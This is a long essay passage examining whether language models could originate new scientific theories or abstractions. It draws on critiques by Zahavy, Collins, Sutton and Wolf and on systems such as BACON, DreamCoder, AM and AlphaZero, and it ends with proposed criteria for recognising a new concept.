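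Hindsight is harder to remove. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that the creators of a rediscovery test know what they are looking for, and that this can influence how they present the data even when they try to be fair. Hla's prompts concerned the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects and radioactivity, all of which turned out to matter, but physicists of the time had no such list. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing it before others showed that it didn't exist. A fairer test would include false leads like this and let the model decide which anomalies deserve attention.

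Shalyt and colleagues suggest artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative. These avoid leaks from old books, but their designers still choose the laws. Shalyt and colleagues also argue that historical tests would be useful whether the models succeed or fail. If AI systems could rediscover old theories but never found new ones, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test.

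That argument only works for a strong model and a well-run test. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed to find general relativity, so one failure is weak evidence about whether a system can form new concepts. But if a model with no leaked knowledge derived the 1.75 arcseconds from a theory of its own, that would refute the claim that language models can never originate a theory, though it would not show that they do so reliably.

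Researchers would learn more by testing models on many discoveries of varying difficulty than on relativity alone. They could measure how often models of different sizes make each discovery, and whether the rate rises with scale. Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist and one of Vafa's co-authors on the orbit experiments, thinks that AI theories should also earn credit for simplicity and for how much they explain, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. Scoring theories this way would give credit to one like Einstein's of 1913.

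A later cutoff would provide more training text. Other groups have trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, although the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Every commercial LLM is also a kind of vintage model, trained on trillions of tokens that predate its cutoff and contain none of the discoveries made since. Researchers can test it fairly on those discoveries without having to clean up a library catalogue, but physicists may not know for many years which of them are comparable to relativity.

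## Is there a reason language models could never originate a theory?

A failed attempt to rediscover relativity shows only that one model failed. Some critics argue more broadly that language models lack something that originating a theory requires, but they disagree about what it is. Tom Zahavy says it is a kind of inference, Harry Collins says membership of a community, Richard Sutton says the ability to judge one's own attempts, and Thomas Wolf says the courage to question one's teachers.

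A critic who argues that language models could never originate a theory can be right about text-only predictors but wrong about the systems on sale in 2026. A text-only predictor learns from documents, continues whatever text a user supplies, and gets no feedback from the world. The systems on sale start out that way, but companies then train them by reinforcement learning and connect them to code, search engines and sometimes laboratory data.

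### Rule, Case and Result

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows a scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It has three ingredients, and each form of inference uses two of them to get the third. In programming terms, the Rule is a function, the Case is its input and the Result is its output. Astronomy has examples of all three forms:

| Form | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
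|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and Case | Result | Newton's law and the planets' positions give next year's position of Uranus |
| Induction | Cases and Results | Rule | The planets' distances and periods give T² = kr³ |
| Abduction | Rule and a surprising Result | Case | Newton's law and the straying of Uranus from its predicted path suggest an unseen planet |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The unseen planet turned out to be Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new Rule, and Zahavy counts inventing a Rule to explain a surprise as abduction too.

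He accepts that LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Grossmann had nearly the right measure of how space and time curve, but dropped it because he wrongly believed that it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

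Zahavy argues that a model cannot come up with a theory's assumptions. Deduction can't supply them because it starts from them. Induction needs data, and almost no data contradicted Newton. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, his theory's assumption that an object's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass) equals its response to gravity (its gravitational mass). The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by an unexplained 43 arcseconds per century. That is about 10,000 kilometres a century, roughly a two-hundredth of the width of one bin in the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues. A network that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. If it also favoured short descriptions of the data, Zahavy argues, it might well have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan without changing the geometry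 of space.

Einstein's starting point for general relativity was the thought, in 1907, that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. Zahavy describes this as a simulated bodily experience, and argues that a model trained on text has no such experience. As a remedy, he proposes simulated worlds in which an AI system can act. In an interactive simulator such as Genie, The Decoder explains, an agent could cut a lift's cable and see what happened. Video generators such as Google's Veo would not be enough, because they show an apple falling only because apples in videos usually fall.

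### Does a new hypothesis need a body?

The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is too strong, even for a text-only predictor. A network gives every token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

A language model calculates the probability of each token using an exponential, which is never zero, so every sentence has some chance of appearing, including one that states a new law of physics. (Developers often block the least likely tokens, but they don't have to.) A hypothesis of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 comes up about once in a million attempts, which a computer can manage. If each token has a probability of 0.1, it comes up once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. So a model can propose hypotheses, and the open questions are how often it proposes good ones and whether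 anything can identify them.

Models have already guessed and tested unknown rules in card games and video games. Zahavy accepts that the grid puzzles of the ARC tests require abduction, since they give too few examples for statistics and no instructions to follow. But he objects that the puzzles cover only half of what Einstein did, because Einstein had to imagine an observation worth explaining before he could explain it.

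Researchers have also built agents meant to revise their own assumptions. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) describes one that keeps several tentative principles and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. A principle's probability rises when it made the latest result more likely than its rivals did. When results fit none of the principles well, the agent can add new ones. This is a mechanical version of abduction, but it depends on results that the existing principles don't explain, and Einstein had hardly any such results to work from.

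*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives mixed support to the idea of sampling and testing. An LLM agent had to find the short DNA pattern that a protein attaches to, given longer stretches of DNA where the protein was known to attach. Following a version of the scientific method, the agent wrote a competitive new algorithm from scratch. But the researchers' tests showed that the method had contributed almost nothing. They concluded that the agent had been sampling what training had put in its weights, not reasoning its way to new knowledge. Sampling still produced an algorithm that worked, so a useful new result doesn't always need anything like a jump, although an algorithm is much easier to score than a theory of gravity.

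The case for a body is weaker than the case about data. Einstein never stood in a lift accelerating through empty space, and the fact that he needed was available in symbols. In a lift that accelerates upwards at a rate g, the floor catches up with any dropped object at the rate g, whatever the object's mass. For an object falling on Earth, Newton's laws give

(inertial mass) × a = (gravitational mass) × g

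The two masses are equal, so a = g again. Anyone who compares the two cases can see that they match. Physicists had known the equation for two centuries and treated the match as a coincidence, but Einstein took it as a sign that gravity and acceleration were the same thing.

Everyone has felt gravity, but almost nobody drew Einstein's conclusion from it. The journalist Ian Leslie, in a commentary on Zahavy's paper, describes another motive. The physics of the day had one kind of law for gravity and another for electricity and magnetism, and Einstein was sure that a single universe must have a single set of laws. A system could have that preference about theories without ever having felt gravity.

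People often cite Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind, as evidence that language can make up for missing senses, but she is a poor test case because she could feel weight and motion. *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions the comparison between Keller and LLMs, and adds that LLMs have proved far more grounded than critics expected.

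Zahavy's remedy might not supply the missing idea either. A simulator built on Newton's mechanics would show objects falling alike in both lifts, but nothing in it would indicate that this mattered, and its light would not bend unless somebody had programmed it to. In a July 2026 speech reported by ScienceNet, Sutton called it extremely narrow to treat world models as low-level physics simulators. He wants a model that can answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy.

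Zahavy is right that prediction error alone gives a learner almost no reason to replace a theory that already predicts nearly everything, and the orbit networks behaved as he would expect. But he also concedes that an AI system could notice the clash between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, much as software finds a bug. A system told to look for such clashes and to prefer theories that remove them would have a reason to keep searching after the prediction error had gone. His argument therefore holds for learning by prediction alone, but it doesn't prove that no system containing a language model could originate a theory.

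### What the written record leaves out

Collins is a sociologist who has spent 45 years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. He and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that scientists make new knowledge mostly by talking, in small groups whose members trust one another, and write it down later. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy the group's odd habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This worked because it kept the connecting wire short, but people could copy it without knowing why, and the explanation was published only later.

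Scientists also use this kind of unwritten knowledge to decide what to ignore. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and it struck them as a typical crank's attack on relativity. A model could perhaps reject such a paper by noticing how rarely its claims appear in respectable journals. But that test would also reject every truly new idea, since almost nothing has been written about it yet.

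In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), Collins extends the argument to language. English belongs to the people who speak it, and no single speaker controls how it changes. Scientists at a frontier similarly have to develop a language together for problems that nobody foresaw. A model trained on text learns this language only after the scientists have developed it.

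Collins accepts that machines make discoveries in closed problems, where people have already agreed what the pieces are and what counts as a result. Chess and predicting the shapes of proteins are examples. He calls fields like molecular biology "hypernormal", because their researchers no longer dispute the basic entities and mostly lack the time and money to work through all the puzzles.

### What BACON was given

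Collins's favourite contrast is between Kepler and BACON, an AI program that researchers in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON looked for combinations of quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. Here is how that leads to Kepler's third law, with distances and periods measured relative to the Earth's:

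| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 | |
| T | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 | Rises with r, so divide r by T |
| r/T | 1.61 | 1 | 0.438 | Falls as r rises, so multiply by r |
| r²/T | 0.621 | 1 | 2.28 | Rises as r/T falls, so multiply the two |
| r³/T² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | Constant, so stop |

The program needs only three steps, but it starts with two clean columns of numbers that already obey the law. Kepler had to work out the distances from the directions of planets in the sky, as seen from a moving Earth. He also had to decide which discrepancies mattered. An 8-arcminute discrepancy would have been noise in a less careful observer's data, but Kepler trusted Tycho Brahe to be more accurate than that, so he rejected an orbit for Mars that matched Brahe's observations to within 8 arcminutes.

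Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro unlabelled readings, a task closer to Kepler's, and the model partly succeeded. But all the readings were sound, so the model did not have to decide which to discard.

### Models in the laboratory

Models now have more contact with laboratories than this argument assumes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were using agents based on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and check its purity. With a two-sentence prompt, the model finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (The Next Web) reports that Claude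 has also designed proteins that bind to other molecules, and that two outside laboratories tested them.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reported an objection much like Collins's, that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools, so it makes little sense to call the AI the discoverer.

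These examples weaken the claim that models see only published text, but they do less to weaken the contrast between closed and open problems. Everyone agrees on what a purity figure means, and molecular biology is the field Collins picked out as suitable for machines. Anthropic also says that most AI discoveries so far have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly.

Collins and Thorne ran their own experiment, using a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks a box, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining box. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried said yes. The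 ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stick with the first box.

The contrast is striking, but the test has problems. The prompt doesn't specify what the contestant wants, and Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, including a plain "yes". They also expect models to pass within a year or two, because people will have discussed the puzzle online by then. Better reasoning would also let models pass, so a pass wouldn't settle who was right. In an earlier variant, the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled this variant perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how.

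The larger difficulty is that their account of science separates having an idea from getting it accepted. New ideas, they write, can come from individual brilliance, chance or even craziness, and the community then argues over them until a few survive. On that view, nothing prevents a model from supplying the idea. It couldn't turn the idea into established knowledge alone, but Einstein couldn't have done that either. They also allow that a model might one day join a group of physicists and learn from their conversations, although it would still lack their general training in physics.

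They have a good explanation of why a text-only predictor is weakest when a field is new, but it does not follow that a system that works alongside scientists must remain weak in new fields.

### Either new or good

In June 2026, Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in *AI Creativity and Discovery* that generative AI's output is never both good and novel at once. He says it is exactly like the work in an old joke about a referee's report, where the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. In his account, a model's output is good when it follows the training data and novel when it follows the random choices made in sampling.

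He argues that discovery takes three steps. A system has to try different things (variation), find out which work (evaluation) and keep the best (selective retention). Evolution and the scientific method both work this way. A model trained only by supervised learning (learning to reproduce given examples) can produce variety but has no means of judging it. When someone asks a model for ten pictures and keeps the best one, the person and the model have made a discovery together, because the person did the judging.

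Taken literally, "never both" is false. The orbit transformer accurately predicted solar systems that it had never seen, and those predictions were new and good. Sutton's argument treats following the data and departing from it as opposites, but a familiar method often gives an unfamiliar answer. A researcher in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* used a formula to reach a similar conclusion to Sutton's, as Futurism reports. A trade-off of this kind can be written as

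creativity = p × (1 − p)

if a word's probability p measures how well it fits and 1 − p measures how new it is. The product can never exceed ¼. But people judge a whole argument, not single words. An argument of 100 steps that each have a probability of 0.9 comes up about once in 38,000 attempts, so every step can be an obvious one while the whole is something that nobody has written.

The point about evaluation is much stronger, as the Go program AlphaGo shows. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It estimated that a human would have chosen its move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol about one time in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose it because it could also estimate which moves led to a win.

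The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, which scored the model's attempts, already had all three of Sutton's steps. He concedes that some language models have been augmented in ways that take them beyond imitation. His list of systems capable of true discovery includes Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on an LLM, and AlphaProof, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning. In July he sounded harsher, saying that LLMs lack goals and rewards and that their way of learning cannot generate new knowledge, according to Yicai (2026). That criticism applies to pre-training, but not to the reinforcement learning that companies now use afterwards.

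AlphaFold, another item on the list, fits his argument less well. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, has objected that it learned to do this by supervised learning. It learned from structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories, not by trying out shapes and getting a reward. Yet it has predicted the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had measured, many of them accurately. If those predictions count as discoveries, then supervised learning can produce discoveries.

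Sutton could reply that people supplied the evaluation by trying many designs for the program and checking its predictions in laboratories. That would preserve the three-step account, but the credit for the discovery would then go to those people, and AlphaFold should come off the list. Goldberg's example is also limited, because AlphaFold gives the shapes of proteins without a theory of why they fold as they do. It is an enormous feat of application, but it isn't evidence that supervised learning can originate a theory.

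### Who scores an unfinished theory?

For models with reinforcement learning, tools and search, the argument depends on whether their output can be scored. A proof checker can score a proof, and a test can score a program. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (The Decoder) considers it an open question how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) likewise finds that systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, make real discoveries when a designer supplies a reliable evaluator and a clear objective.

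A finished theory of gravity can be scored fairly well, since it either predicts the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit or it doesn't. An unfinished theory is harder to score. Einstein took eight years to get from his first insight to the final equations. His 1913 version gave the wrong figure for Mercury, and he kept working on it for two more years, guided mostly by the principles he wanted a theory to satisfy. A system that kept only what scored well on the data might have returned to Newton's theory and added an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit.

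Using another model as the judge doesn't yet solve this. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compared the 6,749 scientists' ratings of AI ideas with those of automated judges. Even the most advanced models agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. A model can therefore learn scientists' taste to some extent, but that taste favours familiar ideas, so a judge that shared it might have undervalued Einstein's 1907 thought about a man falling off a roof.

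### The obedient student

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues partly from his own experience that LLMs fill in gaps between things people already know. He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent an idea that wasn't in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks LLMs have the same problem. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun against all the knowledge of his day, or, as Wolf puts it, against his whole training dataset.

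He told Fortune (2025) that great discoveries are rarely the most likely answer and usually the most interesting one. He isn't impressed by AlphaGo's move 37, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem AlphaGo was solving. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent a game as good as Go.

François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, answers the part about likelihood by pointing out that the human text a language model learns to predict includes the writing of people who had new ideas. The model learns what text tends to follow a given passage, rather than one majority opinion. The likely continuation of "Most astronomers in 1500 believed that" is that the Earth stands still, while the likely continuation of the opening chapters of Copernicus's book is an argument that it moves. To predict Copernicus well, a model has to learn something about how a person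 argues against the prevailing view.

This refutes the simple version of Wolf's claim, in which predicting likely text must mean repeating accepted views. It doesn't establish that models learn how to have good new ideas. Most of what Copernicus and Einstein left behind is finished work, with few of the false starts that led to it. A network can also lower its prediction error on a famous book by memorising it. And the training data contain many more people who were as sure as Copernicus that everyone else was wrong, but were mistaken. A model could learn to sound like a revolutionary without learning to tell good new ideas from bad ones, which would require the evaluation that Sutton describes.

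Some evidence still favours Wolf. In Evans's study, human scientists proposed null hypotheses, but the models never did so unprompted. Proposing a null hypothesis is a modest way of asking whether everyone is wrong. But this was the models' default behaviour, and a researcher can tell a model to look for effects that might not exist. Models will also contradict experts when they can check the answer, as Astra did when it told physicists that their solutions contained mistakes.

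One of Wolf's supporting claims has not held up well. He wrote in March 2025 that LLMs had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Three months later, RAND's commentary similarly found no LLM discovery comparable to August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. The formula for gluons, which came less than a year later, was new knowledge, but not a new concept like Kekulé's.

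Wolf never says the limit is permanent. His forecast assumes that current trends continue, and he expects models to be obedient only until developers find a way to reward them for questioning what they were taught. But that reward may come very late. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and nobody had good telescopic evidence for it until 1610.

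## What would count as a machine creating a new abstraction?

Wolf compared language models with Copernicus, and RAND's commentary compared them with Kekulé. Both assume that people would recognise a new concept if a machine produced one. Relativity is easy to recognise as a new concept, but a useful routine in a computer program or an odd-looking plan in chess is harder, so the argument needs testable criteria.

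### A strong move or a new game

Most discussions start from the philosopher Margaret Boden. She considers an idea creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable, as Duede explains in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her description of it as linking ideas "that were previously only indirectly linked". Swanson's work on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome fits that description well. Exploratory creativity finds new places in an existing space of possibilities, and transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its rules.

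AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory, according to *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), because it obeyed the rules of Go. Relativity was transformational because Einstein dropped a rule assumed in Newton's mechanics, that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis makes much the same distinction by asking whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than a great new strategy for playing it. He would want to see several such inventions. Wolf set the same challenge. In *Can AI create a new game?*, Loukides (2017) posed an earlier version that ruled out tic-tac-toe but would have accepted Othello.

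Machines can already invent new games. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi combined rules from existing games to produce Yavalath, in which a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. People bought and played it. Hassabis's test therefore depends almost entirely on whether a game is "elegant", which players may need years to judge.

Boden's third kind of creativity has a similar problem. Letting a chess knight move three squares and one to the side changes the rules of chess, but nobody would compare that change with relativity. Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it also depends on how the space is defined. Relativity breaks Newton's rules, but a program that found it by searching the space of all possible mathematical theories would only be exploring. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) suggests that Boden, writing today, would have to ask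 whether AI's output is real conceptual change or very sophisticated recombination. Her categories alone can't answer that, because they classify an idea by the rules it changes and not by what people can do with it afterwards.

### What a concept saves

A more measurable approach treats a concept as a form of compression. Suppose a document contains the same 30-symbol pattern 20 times, which takes 600 symbols. Defining a one-symbol name for the pattern takes 31 symbols (the name plus the pattern), and writing the name 20 times takes another 20. The total is 51 symbols, which is 549 fewer. If the pattern appeared only once, using a name would make the document two symbols longer.

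*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the general formula:

total length = length of the library + sum of the lengths of the programs written with it

The library is the list of definitions, and a new definition earns its place if it lowers the total.

Literal repetition is the least interesting case. One program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Both go through the list, do something to each item and build a new list from the results, and they differ only in what they do to each item. A definition with a gap for that operation covers both programs, as well as many that nobody has written yet. Programmers call it "map". The laws of gravity and electric force have a common form too:

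F = G m₁ m₂ / r²  and  F = k q₁ q₂ / r²

where the q's are electric charges and k is another constant. A single definition, c × a × b / r², covers both.

### A program that builds its own library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) describes a system that finds such definitions for itself. The system, which is not a language model, searches for short programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to suggest which pieces to try. It works in cycles of three phases. In the "wake" phase, it looks for programs that solve the tasks. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites those programs in many equivalent ways, looks for parts they share, and adds a part to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and programs. In the second "sleep" phase, it generates practice problems from the enlarged library and trains the neural network on them.

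The rewriting matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. One pair of simple list programs had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, and the system found "map" among them by storing the parts those rewritings had in common only once.

Later definitions build on earlier ones. In the list tasks, DreamCoder first learned a function that picks out the items that pass a test. It used that function to define one that finds the largest number in a list, and used that in turn to define one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls when written with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take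 more than 10⁷² years.

The difference is so large because the number of programs to search is roughly the number of available functions raised to the power of the program's length. With ten functions, there are 10³² ways to make 32 choices. Adding 20 more functions gives 30 options at each step, but a five-step program then has only 30⁵, or about 24 million, possibilities. (These numbers of functions are only for illustration.)

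To check that the results depended on compression, the researchers built versions that stored whole solutions in the library without looking for common parts. In every domain they tested, the full system solved more of the tasks it had not trained on than these versions did. On a set of text-editing problems, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

In the physics test, DreamCoder received numerical examples of 60 laws and identities from revision sheets for American exams. It started with basic arithmetic and functions for handling lists. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities by first building vector algebra and then defining more specialised concepts, including the inverse-square form shared by gravity and electric force.

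This is a real abstraction, and the program found it without anyone defining it in advance. However, Ellis and colleagues supplied the right variables for each law, as BACON's designers had. They also took the laws from a list that physicists had already judged worth learning. Vector algebra shortens such a list because physicists wrote the laws in a world where vectors are useful and left out the countless relationships that vectors don't help to express.

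### When there is too little to compress

Compression is a much poorer guide when a learner has only a few examples. A concept might take 200 symbols to define and save ten with each use. With only three known uses, it would make the total 170 symbols longer, and a system that kept only what shortened the total would discard it. If physicists later found another 97 uses, it would save 800 symbols overall. Zahavy's example of general relativity is an extreme case, because the theory had almost no unexplained data in its favour at first.

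With scarce data, a compact rule can also be a coincidence. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, roughly followed the rule

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, and so on. The rule replaced a list of separate distances with one short formula. It even gave about the right distance for Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781. But it puts Neptune at 38.8, and Neptune is really at about 30.1. Today most astronomers do not regard the rule as a law of nature.

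Having a lot of data doesn't fully solve the problem either. A program that compresses English text will give "of the" a short code because the phrase is common, even though nobody learns anything from it. Compression measures how much a concept helps with the existing data, whereas scientists want concepts that will help with future problems. Ellis and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing DreamCoder on new tasks, but those tasks came from the same collections as the old ones.

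### AM and the question of who found the numbers

An earlier program, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), used rules of thumb rather than compression to decide which concepts were worth keeping. It started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 rules. Some rules created new concepts and others estimated how interesting a concept was. AM dropped dull concepts and spent more time on the promising ones.

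One of AM's rules was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting function. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes (leaving aside 1). AM also proposed the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. This led to questions that were new to Lenat, although the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat reported that AM discovered no mathematics by itself that was new to humanity.

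In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) examined how AM had reached the concept of number. AM weakened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they were the same length. Another rule then searched for a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. The lists (cat, dog, hat) and (red, blue, green) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of T's "Numbers". Haase objected that the link between (T, T, T) and the idea of three things came from Lenat, not AM.

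The name seems to me the weaker part of the objection.

AM then defined addition and multiplication on these lists, so they worked as numbers regardless of what anyone called them. Haase's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the rule that produced the lists of T's worked only once, because it could not process its own output. Haase concluded that a discovery program needs concepts it can use to form further concepts. DreamCoder later formed concepts this way when it used "nth largest" to build sorting.

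Other researchers found it hard to tell why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced its limits to its inability to discover powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up. They also asked where the meaning of a machine's concepts "really resides", a question similar to Haase's about the T's.

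### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

The strongest evidence from board games comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can use to solve problems and that contains nothing irrelevant.

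Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the network's activity along the chosen line with its activity along lines it had rejected, and looked for a set of weights v such that

v · z (chosen line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

at every step. Here z is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity in a position, and v · z is their weighted sum. If a plan works by increasing something, such as control of the board, v should pick that thing out. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) The method favours weights that are mostly zero, which keeps the concept small. Schut and colleagues concentrated on positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late.

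Fewer than two in every hundred candidate concepts survived two stages of filtering. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining.

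Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

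In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's move weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

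The study is small, and no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The novelty test shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so someone may already have had the idea. The researchers could not fully explain in words what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and some of the ideas involved, such as provoking a weakness, were already familiar. In Boden's terms, at least some of these concepts may be new combinations.

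The AlphaZero result is good evidence against the idea that a neural network can hold only concepts that people already have. But AlphaZero isn't a language model, and it had a clear measure of success in every game it played, so the result doesn't show that an LLM could develop new concepts in a science without such a measure.

### Five criteria and what slips past them

These cases suggest five criteria for a new abstraction:

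| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The training data did not contain it | Control the data or search them |
| It is more than a new name | Replace the name with its definition and see what becomes harder |
| It makes other problems easier | Compare solvers with and without it, using equal time and computing power |
| It extends beyond the cases that produced it | Try it on a different kind of case |
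| Others can learn and use it | Teach it, then set new problems |

A concept can be new to the machine that forms it without being new to people, and researchers should report these two kinds of novelty separately. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This shows that a machine can form concepts that were absent from its training data, but these concepts added nothing to human knowledge because players had known them for generations.

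The rule against renaming needs care because one can always replace a defined term with its definition. DreamCoder's sorting program, for example, still works with all 32 calls written out. The test is how much harder the problem becomes without the term. Length alone is a bad measure of that difficulty, since writing "DNA" instead of "deoxyribonucleic acid" shortens a biology book without giving its readers a new idea.

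Problems can also become easier without any new concept. Duede gives the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. A computer can add them one at a time. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, so the sum is 50 × 101 = 5,050. His idea also quickly gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, as 500 × 1,001 = 500,500. A faster computer would speed up the first method, and a stored list of answers would make it unnecessary, but neither would reveal the pairs. So both groups of solvers need the same computing power, and the test problems should be new.

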